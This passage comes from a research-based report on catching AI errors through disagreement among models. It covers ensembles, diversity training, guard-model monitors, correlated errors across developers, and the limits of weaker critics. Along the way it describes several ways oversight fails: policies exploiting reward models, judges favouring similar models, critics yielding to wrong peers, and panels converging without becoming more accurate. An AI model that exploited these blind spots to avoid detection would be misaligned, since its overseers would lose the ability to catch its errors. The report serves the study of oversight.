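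Disagreement gave no protection here because the reward models agreed that these changes were improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but not far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same mistaken rule. A policy that is continually optimized for higher scores is likely to produce outputs far from that data.

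Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs and noticed the habits that the committee had missed. They then confirmed them with simple measurements of length, copying, and the share of lists and numbers. An insurer could similarly compare its delegate's recent decisions with older ones, for example by tracking the refusal rate or how often explanations cite a particular clause. This doesn't require critics, but someone has to think of the right thing to count.

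### Training models to disagree

If every model learns the same rule from ordinary training, developers can instead train the models to differ. Lee and colleagues' two-stage method, DivDis, needs labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new cases.

In the first stage, DivDis trains one network with two or more output layers, called *heads*. Each head has to give the right answers on the old cases. On the new cases, training penalises the heads according to how well one head's answers can be predicted from another's. It penalises predictability because a head rewarded only for giving opposite answers could look for the letter and reverse its answer, and so still depend on the same feature. A second, optional penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to every new case.

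In the second stage, the software ranks the new cases by how much the heads' predictions differ and asks a person to label those at the top. It then keeps the head that predicted the most of these labels correctly. For the ash cloud claims, one head might rely on the letter and the other on the cancellation. If a reviewer approved a few claims for cancelled flights that had no letter, the software would keep the head that relies on the cancellation.

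This is closer to active learning than to escalation. The two heads may disagree on half of the new claims, far too many to review individually, but reviewers can use the answers to a few to choose which rule to apply to all of them. Lee and colleagues usually requested 16 labels, and in one image test a single label was enough.

DivDis was tested on photographs of birds. In the training data, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The test also included water birds on land and land birds on water. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

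| Method, with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels to choose the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds reliably. Asking a person about the cases where members disagree can identify the right rule only if some member has learned it.

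DivDis was less impressive on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. Its worst-group accuracy was 55%, whether or not researchers could use labelled groups for tuning. The best competing method reached 81% with those labels and 41% without them.

The method by Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT, trains the models one after another. The first learns in the usual way. The second learns to match the labels on the old cases while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled new ones. For a yes-or-no decision, the penalty for agreement on a new case is

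−ln(p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to paying the claim. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that they give different answers if each answers at random according to its probabilities. If both give 90% to payment, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 90% to refusal instead, the penalty is only 0.20.

On the coloured digits, the better D-BAT model reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. D-BAT also made ensembles less confident about unfamiliar objects, which is more relevant to escalation. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, then showed them images from another dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 90%, while the D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensembles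 were only slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

Both methods depend on the unlabelled cases they are given. In another test by Pagliardini and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Both the digit and the photograph predicted the label in training, but only the photograph did in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way got 50% right, no better than guessing. D-BAT reached 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test data, but only 58.0% when their photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. An insurer may have no suitable unlabelled claims when the first claims of a new kind arrive.

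D-BAT can also fail when new cases are easy to recognise as new. If the insurer has just redesigned its claim form, the second model could learn to copy the first on old forms and contradict it on new ones. It would then satisfy the training objective without learning anything about cancellations, and the system would escalate every claim on the new form. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later found that both methods' results depend heavily on the choice of network and how it was pretrained. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that either method will work on another.

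Detectron, introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), uses the same idea to test whether a whole batch is unfamiliar. It trains new models to agree with an existing classifier on the old data and disagree with it on the new batch. If the batch resembles the old data, the models can't easily do both, because the old labels already determine most of the answers. If they often disagree with the classifier on the batch, the batch is probably different.

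Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly when the batch was small, and it can work with as few as ten new cases. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours it for that reason and because it needs little tuning. But a positive result shows only that the batch has changed, not which decisions are wrong, so the insurer still has to decide which claims to review.

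The test also relies on the correct answer to a given claim staying the same. If the payment rules change, as in the earlier example of shared bias, but the claims look the same, the test cannot detect the change.

### Monitors and agents

Recent work applies disagreement to *guard models*, which judge whether a conversation with a language model is safe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trains five guard models on the same conversations and uses the highest of their danger scores. If four models score a strange conversation at 0.1 and one scores it at 0.9, the result is 0.9, so one high score is enough to flag the conversation. The maximum suits oversight better than the average, which would be 0.26. But the conversation still passes if all five models score it at 0.1.

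The same benchmark includes detectors that do not depend on disagreement. One measures how improbable the text of the conversation is under a language model. Another measures how far the model's internal activations are from those produced by the training conversations. Either could flag a strange conversation that all five guard models wrongly classify as safe, although a strange conversation may be harmless.

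For agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, the committee can predict what will happen next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, includes a detector that trains several predictors on different random samples of an agent's past experience and measures the variance of their predictions. Such predictors often disagree more where they have little experience or where the environment behaves differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends treating disagreement as a sign that the models lack knowledge, not as a complete measure of abnormality.

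A warehouse robot could use this score to decide when to stop and call a person. If it had never handled a soft package, its predictors might disagree about where a push would move the package, and the robot could call for help before pushing. If a familiar floor became slippery without looking any different, the predictors would receive the same inputs and agree as closely as before. The robot would detect the change sooner by comparing their prediction with where the package actually went, which it can do only after the push.

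## How often are different AI systems wrong together, and does choosing different ones help?

To catch the delegate's errors, an insurer needs critics that make different mistakes. The obvious way to get them is to buy models from different developers. Decades ago, engineers tried a similar approach with ordinary software by having different people each write the same program.

### Independently written programs

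In *N-version programming*, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side while software compares their outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two uses. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both systems resemble escalation, except that disagreement triggered a safe fallback instead of human review.

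Some engineers also wanted to test software by running two versions on many cases and counting an output as correct whenever the versions agreed, because two programs seemed unlikely to contain the same fault. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments used this method and so could have missed any fault that both versions shared.

To test whether programs written separately fail independently, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the main trial of a million cases. Six programs never failed in the trial, and the rest were right on more than 99% of cases. Yet as many as eight programs failed on the same case, and failures coincided substantially more often than independence would predict. The students also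 gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes if they find the same parts difficult.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. A recent repetition with AI supports the original finding. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed an entry test on a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

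That count understates the problem because it includes each case only once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The effect on voting is much larger. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If failures were independent, the average group of three would have failed on fewer than one case in the million.

Voting still removed two-thirds of the failures, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, so Ron and colleagues consider the method useful in practice. But programs by different agents and in different languages often failed on the same cases. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. An insurer with an ambiguous policy clause could have the same problem with every model it buys.

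It is also hard to prove that systems almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. The problem is milder for an insurer, but if its reviewers check 3,000 claims on which all the systems agree and find no errors, the true error rate on such claims could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

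### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models on Stanford's public leaderboard, Helm. Most Hugging Face questions had ten options and the Helm questions had four, so two wrong answers are more likely to match by chance on Helm.

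| How often two wrong models choose the same option | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Average pair of models | 42% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 7 points | 2 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 5 points | 13.5 points |

A regression estimated each increase with the other factors held constant. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. On Hugging Face, where model designs are public, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points.

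The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of the delegate's errors that escalation would miss. Suppose a critic is wrong on half of the delegate's errors and chooses the same option as the delegate on 60% of those. It repeats 30% of the delegate's errors, and escalation catches the other 70%. If both models chose at random among three wrong options when both were wrong, the critic would repeat about 17%.

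Two accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong, which is awkward for an insurer that wants the best models available. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, two good models that find the right answer are marked as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's recorded errors. The questions that good models still get wrong may also be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers, which could lead both models to choose the same one.

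Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Shared errors also affect models that judge other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, they overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than that one, because wrong answers the models shared with it counted as right.

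### Measuring similarity apart from accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

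CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer to a question if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products gives this chance for a single question. If only final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1.

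The chance agreement describes two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the right option average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *m* options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would be expected to agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

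An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. CAPA counts different wrong answers as a disagreement, which suits escalation because differing answers would send the case to a person.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge other models' answers without the answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A critic that resembles the delegate may therefore approve too many of its decisions.

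They also found that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. A second capable model therefore catches a smaller share of the first model's errors than its accuracy suggests. The total number of unanimous errors does not necessarily rise, because more capable models also make fewer errors.

### Three forecasters

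The figure for forecasts is higher but harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation.

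Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster, and contrasts their correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between people. But the outcome is part of every model's error, which raises the correlation even between unrelated forecasts. If two forecasters guessed independently, with guesses that varied around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The figures for people come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable.

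Spiro's figures also imply that GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts typically differed by about 25 percentage points, which is more than enough for a disagreement score to detect. Subtracting one model's error from the other's gives this gap, because both errors are measured against the same outcome.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error. This kind of shared bias, described earlier, does not show up in the distance between the forecasts.

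### Nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a committee of nine models from seven developers, much like one an insurer might assemble. It included two models from OpenAI, two from Meta and one each from Anthropic and Google. The models had to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running through snow" implies that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the dogs are asleep, and leaves open whether they are siblings. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

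The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ. φ is 0 if the two judges err together as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average over all pairs, φ̄, was 0.391.

Kohli converts this into a number of *effective votes*. If *n* independent errors each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. For *k* errors with an average correlation of φ̄, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)/k. Setting the two equal gives

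n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

For the nine judges, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so averaging their errors reduces the variance only about as much as averaging the errors of two independent judges. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average. With the same correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the vote of nine independent judges with the same kinds of error would have been right on about 94%.

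### The nine judges as an escalation rule

Escalation needs only one dissenting judge, so the same correlations harm it less than they harm voting. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but they split between the two wrong labels, so those items would still go to a person.

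The table applies three escalation rules to Kohli's counts. The panel's majority vote was wrong on 280 items. When a rule escalates an item, the reviewer replaces that vote with the most common human label. The last column shows the error that would remain if the same number of items, chosen at random, went to the reviewer.

| Escalate if at least | Escalation rate | Recall | Precision | Residual error | Residual error, random choice |
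|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge dissents | 68% | 90% | 37% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| 2 judges dissent | 50% | 76% | 42% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 judges dissent | 17% | 32% | 53% | 19.1% | 23.3% |

Disagreement works better than random selection under every rule, but catching 90% of the errors requires reviewing more than two-thirds of the items. An organisation that could review only 17% of the items would leave most of the errors in place.

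The first rule gives almost the same result if the best judge acts as the delegate and the other eight as critics. All eight critics repeated 29 of the delegate's 282 errors (10%). Independent critics would almost never have all repeated the same error.

"Correct" here means only that an answer matches the most common of 100 human answers. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from this third. On those 51 items, an average of 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of the unanimous errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The reviewer in the table is also unrealistically accurate, because one person would often differ from the most common answer.

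Ambiguity does not fully explain why the judges are wrong together. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice does not depend on a human vote. There the panel provided 1.99 effective votes.

Kohli estimates that human panels would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But this estimate comes from simulated panels whose members draw their answers independently from the recorded labels, so ten real people might share more errors than the simulated members do.

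### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The nine judges were all fairly similar in accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models whose accuracy varied more, using 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the worst, Cohere's Command R, got 57.7%.

A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best model alone. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer.

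A human reviewer could correct the models' errors if the questions reached them. Of 305 questions, all 15 models were right on 95, all were wrong on 5, and some were right and others wrong on the remaining 205. If every disagreement went to a lawyer, the lawyer would review at least 205 questions (67%), plus up to 5 more if the models chose different wrong answers on the questions they all missed. If the lawyer made no mistakes, at most 5 errors (1.6%) would remain.

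Most of the questions sent to the lawyer are false alarms. With Gemini as the delegate, there are only 29 errors to find, so precision is between 12% and 14%, and the lawyer would read seven to nine questions for each error found. Reviewing the same number of questions chosen at random would leave about 3% of the answers wrong, so all 14 critics together catch roughly 5 to 10 more errors in 305 answers than random selection would.

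Weak critics cause many of the false alarms. Command R got 129 questions wrong and Gemini 29, so Command R must have been wrong on at least 100 questions that Gemini got right. Even with Command R as the only critic, the insurer would send at least a third of the questions to the lawyer. A committee of the strongest models would send fewer, but it might leave out the only model that got a particular question right.

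Some of the five unanimous failures are weak evidence of what the models know about law. Manrique and colleagues judge one question ambiguous, and another depends on a document that the models did not have. The right answer to two was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a specific option instead. Models from many developers share this tendency, so adding more models would not help.

### Does choosing different developers help?

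Models from the same developer share more errors, but the difference is often small, as in Kim and colleagues' regression. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.436 between judges from the same developer and 0.389 between judges from different developers. The gap was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109, though the panel had only two same-developer pairs.

The reward models described earlier also had fewer overrated summaries in common when they were pretrained separately. Models from different developers usually have different pretraining, but the developers may still use much of the same public text.

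Kohli's other results give less reason to choose by developer. The three pairs with the highest error correlations all came from different developers:

| Pair of judges | Error correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Average pair from the same developer | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 |

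Kohli's panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers provided 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models' accuracy can matter more than whether they come from the same company.

The Colombian results seem to support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer and found that the groups followed capability rather than developer. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goel and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison. Given the models' accuracies, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of questions if their errors were independent, and Opus and Sonnet on 70%. The grouping could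 therefore look much the same even if developers mattered a great deal.

Measuring errors directly is a better way to choose systems that err differently than going by the developer's name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the delegate, Kohli's figures imply that Claude was also wrong on about 72% of Gemini's errors, while Llama 4 Scout was wrong on about 44%. The two critics had almost the same accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. The best panel of five judges provided 2.17 effective votes, practically as many as all nine judges together.

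An insurer could make this comparison on past claims with known answers. But if it tries many combinations of critics, the best one will look good partly by luck, so the insurer should test the chosen critics on claims it did not use to select them. Critics that differ on ordinary claims may also make the same mistakes on new kinds of claims.

Choosing a different type of model may reduce shared errors more than choosing a different developer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of classifier on the same images. Two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other kinds of classifier. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial sentences, correlations were more widespread, which they suggest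 is because all eight use the transformer design. The image classifiers were small and the researchers did not try to make them accurate, so the weak correlations may partly reflect poor models failing in different ways.

### A second reviewer from another developer

Most of these tests compare answers to fixed questions. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, instead tested reviewers that look for faults in finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Five deliberate errors were then added to each piece, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

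When each reviewer saw only the finished piece, two separate reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference was statistically significant and seems to favour choosing the second reviewer from a different developer.

But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. This difference was not significant, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from using a different reviewer or a stronger one.

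The reviewers found partly different errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for Claude paired with GPT-5.4 or Gemini Flash. Their misses still overlapped more than expected by chance. The mixed pair missed 65 errors, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have missed about 54.

Several details weaken the main result. The number of errors Claude's reviews found varied greatly between runs (56, 37 and 29), and the headline comparison uses one of the better combinations. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Software decided whether a reviewer had found an error, partly by matching keywords in Korean. In the run behind the headline figures, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some errors that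 Claude found.

### Stronger reviewers and less information

Song compared single reviews using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6%, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, lower than the 27.1% Claude scored when it reviewed its own work in the session that produced it, though Song did not test that difference. So a cheap model from another developer is not obviously a better critic than a second copy of the delegate.

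Which model scored higher also depended on the kind of work. On code, Claude's fresh review scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4's scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Claude's scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4's scored 42.1%. Song did not test these differences either, but they suggest that the best critic for travel claims may not be the best for medical claims.

Another way to make a critic more independent is to withhold information that might steer it towards the delegate's answer. Song gave each outside reviewer the finished piece either with or without the request that produced it. Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini Pro and +3.0 for Gemini Flash. Song did not test these changes for significance. Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed reviews count as finding nothing.

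The evidence on hiding the delegate's conversation is also mixed. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude reviewed its own work either in the original session or in a new one that contained only the finished piece. Reviews in the new session scored 28.6%, significantly higher than the 21.7% for repeated reviews in the original session, but not significantly different from the 27.1% for single reviews there. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over single reviews. Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with doubtful records and averaging over the remaining runs.

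Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels and making the answers more random made little difference to Kohli's panel, which had 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes in each case. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94. All nine judges received the same new instructions in each test, so the results do not show what would happen if each judge had a different task, such as checking dates, exclusions or signs of fraud.

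Giving models different information helps only if the difference affects the answer. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices, withholding a different fact about the area from each. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because the remaining facts carried most of the same information. An insurer would probably see the same result if it hid the customer's age from one critic and the ticket price from another.

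Missing information may matter more. Several of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document the models did not have or on a court ruling issued after their training. Manrique and colleagues tested every model without internet access, so a different developer's model would usually have lacked the same information. A single critic that could look up the ruling might have dissented, even if it were another copy of the delegate.

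## Does the signal survive a delegate that is more capable than its critics, or trained to satisfy them?

In most of the tests so far, the critics were about as accurate as the delegate, and nobody had trained the delegate to satisfy them. An insurer that buys the best delegate on the market may have only weaker critics to choose from, and the delegate's developer may have used similar critics to train it.

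### A weaker critic

Suppose the delegate is wrong on 1% of claims, and a critic that decides each claim itself is wrong on 20%. The delegate is right on nearly all the claims the critic gets wrong, so they disagree on at least 19% of claims. Even if all the delegate's errors are escalated, they make up at most about one in twenty escalated claims.

The table applies this to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 10 of which the delegate gets wrong. In the first three rows, the critic's errors are independent of the delegate's.

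| Critic's error rate | Claims escalated | Delegate errors among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 59 | 9 or 10 | 16% |
| 20% | 206 | 8 | 4% |
| 20%, and the critic repeats 8 of the 10 errors | 194 | 2 | 1% |

Precision in the third row is still four times the 1% that random selection would give. But the reviewers would see 198 right decisions and only 8 wrong ones. If they overturned more than 4% of the right ones, they would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught all 8.

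In the fourth row, choosing claims for review by disagreement is no better than choosing them at random, because the critic agrees with the delegate on about 80% of all claims and on 80% of the delegate's errors. This case is plausible because a claim that a strong delegate gets wrong is probably hard for a weak critic too.

Stronger critics would reduce the false alarms, but more capable models tend to share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges.

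### Checking instead of solving

The 19% figure applies only to a critic that decides each claim itself. A critic that checks the delegate's work may object to far fewer right decisions. If the delegate's error rate is *e*, and the critic objects to a share *h* of wrong decisions and a share *f* of right ones, then

precision = h × e / (h × e + f × (1 − e)).

If the delegate's error rate e is 1%, and a critic objects to 60% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, only 11% of its objections are correct. Catching every error would raise this to only 17%, while cutting false objections from 5% to 0.6% of right decisions would raise it to 50%. When the delegate is very good, a critic is useful mainly if it rarely objects to right decisions.

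Checking can be easier than solving. A reviewer may have to read a whole policy to find the clause that excludes a claim, but only that clause to confirm that it does. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument formally. If a question has one right answer, anyone who can solve it can check an answer by solving the question and comparing. Someone who can only check would have to try possible answers one at a time to find the right one.

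When a task has many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking it. It is easy to produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of connections, but it can be hard to tell whether two given networks differ. An insurer's delegate might likewise write a ten-page explanation more easily than a critic could confirm every statement in it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. The models consistently judged more steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and the paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because its verdict would be right whenever the step was. The result therefore shows only that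 the models' checking was more accurate than approving every step would have been. The models also checked their own work, not a stronger model's.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as checkers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models producing the answers became stronger, and it was also small on hard problems. The paper explains that a more capable checker does not overcome the difficulty of those problems, so the small gap doesn't show that cheap critics are good enough for an insurer.

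Factual questions may give critics even less advantage, because there is often no working to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap between models' ability to produce and to check answers on one set of factual questions, and another that found models were better at producing answers than checking them. It argues that the first finding does not rule out a gap for facts in general. The small critics in Gorbett and Jana's tests were also poor at judging answers directly.

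Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment avoid much of this uncertainty. A program can confirm that a claim arrived before the deadline or that the payments add up, no matter how capable the delegate is, but it cannot decide whether a customer took reasonable care of a suitcase.

### Reading the delegate's answer

A critic has to read the delegate's answer to check it, and may then adopt it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured this with 23 open models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The researchers wrote those peer answers themselves so they could make them all wrong.

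The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one their peers gave. GPQA contains hard science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual ones.

| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The first row is closest to a critic reading a delegate's decision. Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that models had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still led models to reverse 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

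The same openness also lets a critic correct its mistakes. Models that had answered an MMLU question incorrectly switched to the right answer 59.6% of the time when four peers all gave it. In escalation, a critic that yields to the delegate removes a false alarm if the delegate is right but lowers recall if it is wrong.

Suppose the weak critic in the third row of the first table sees the delegate's decisions and gives in to them at the rates measured with four peers on MMLU. Its false alarms fall from 198 to about 80, and the errors it catches fall from 8 to about 6. Precision rises from 4% to 7%, and recall drops from 80% to about 60%. Showing the critic the delegate's decisions has much the same effect here as raising the escalation threshold, except that the insurer does not control how far the threshold rises.

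Hussain and Nielbo tried five wordings of the instructions to make models yield less to wrong peers. The more a wording helped models keep their own correct answers, the less often they accepted correct answers from peers. The strongest wording raised the share of correct answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct peer answers they accepted by 15.3 points.

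Reasoning step by step before answering was the one exception. It raised the two shares by 7.2 and 9.6 points in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, but brought no clear gain in subjects that depend on recall. An insurer's critic could therefore calculate the refund from the policy before giving a verdict, but reasoning would help less if the answer depended on an airline rule it had to remember.

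Model size may also matter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters followed wrong peers 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models with at most 4 billion. Hussain and Nielbo found no link with size, though all of their models had more than 4 billion parameters. They did find that models with higher accuracy on MMLU and GPQA yielded less.

### Reading one another's verdicts

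Critics that discuss a case before voting can come to agree without becoming more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether programs were correct, and ran tests on the programs to get the right answers. The models first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning, then voted again.

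The share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange. The table compares the blind verdicts with those after the third exchange, on the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round.

| | Blind verdicts | After three exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 24 | 22 |
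| Wrong verdicts with at least one dissenter | 16 | 0 |

If a single dissenting vote were enough to send a program to a reviewer, the blind votes would catch 16 of the 24 errors and the final votes would catch none. But the blind votes would send 176 of the 291 programs to a reviewer, and a random 176 would include about 15 of the errors. On these programs, the mere presence of a dissenter was a weak signal even before the exchange.

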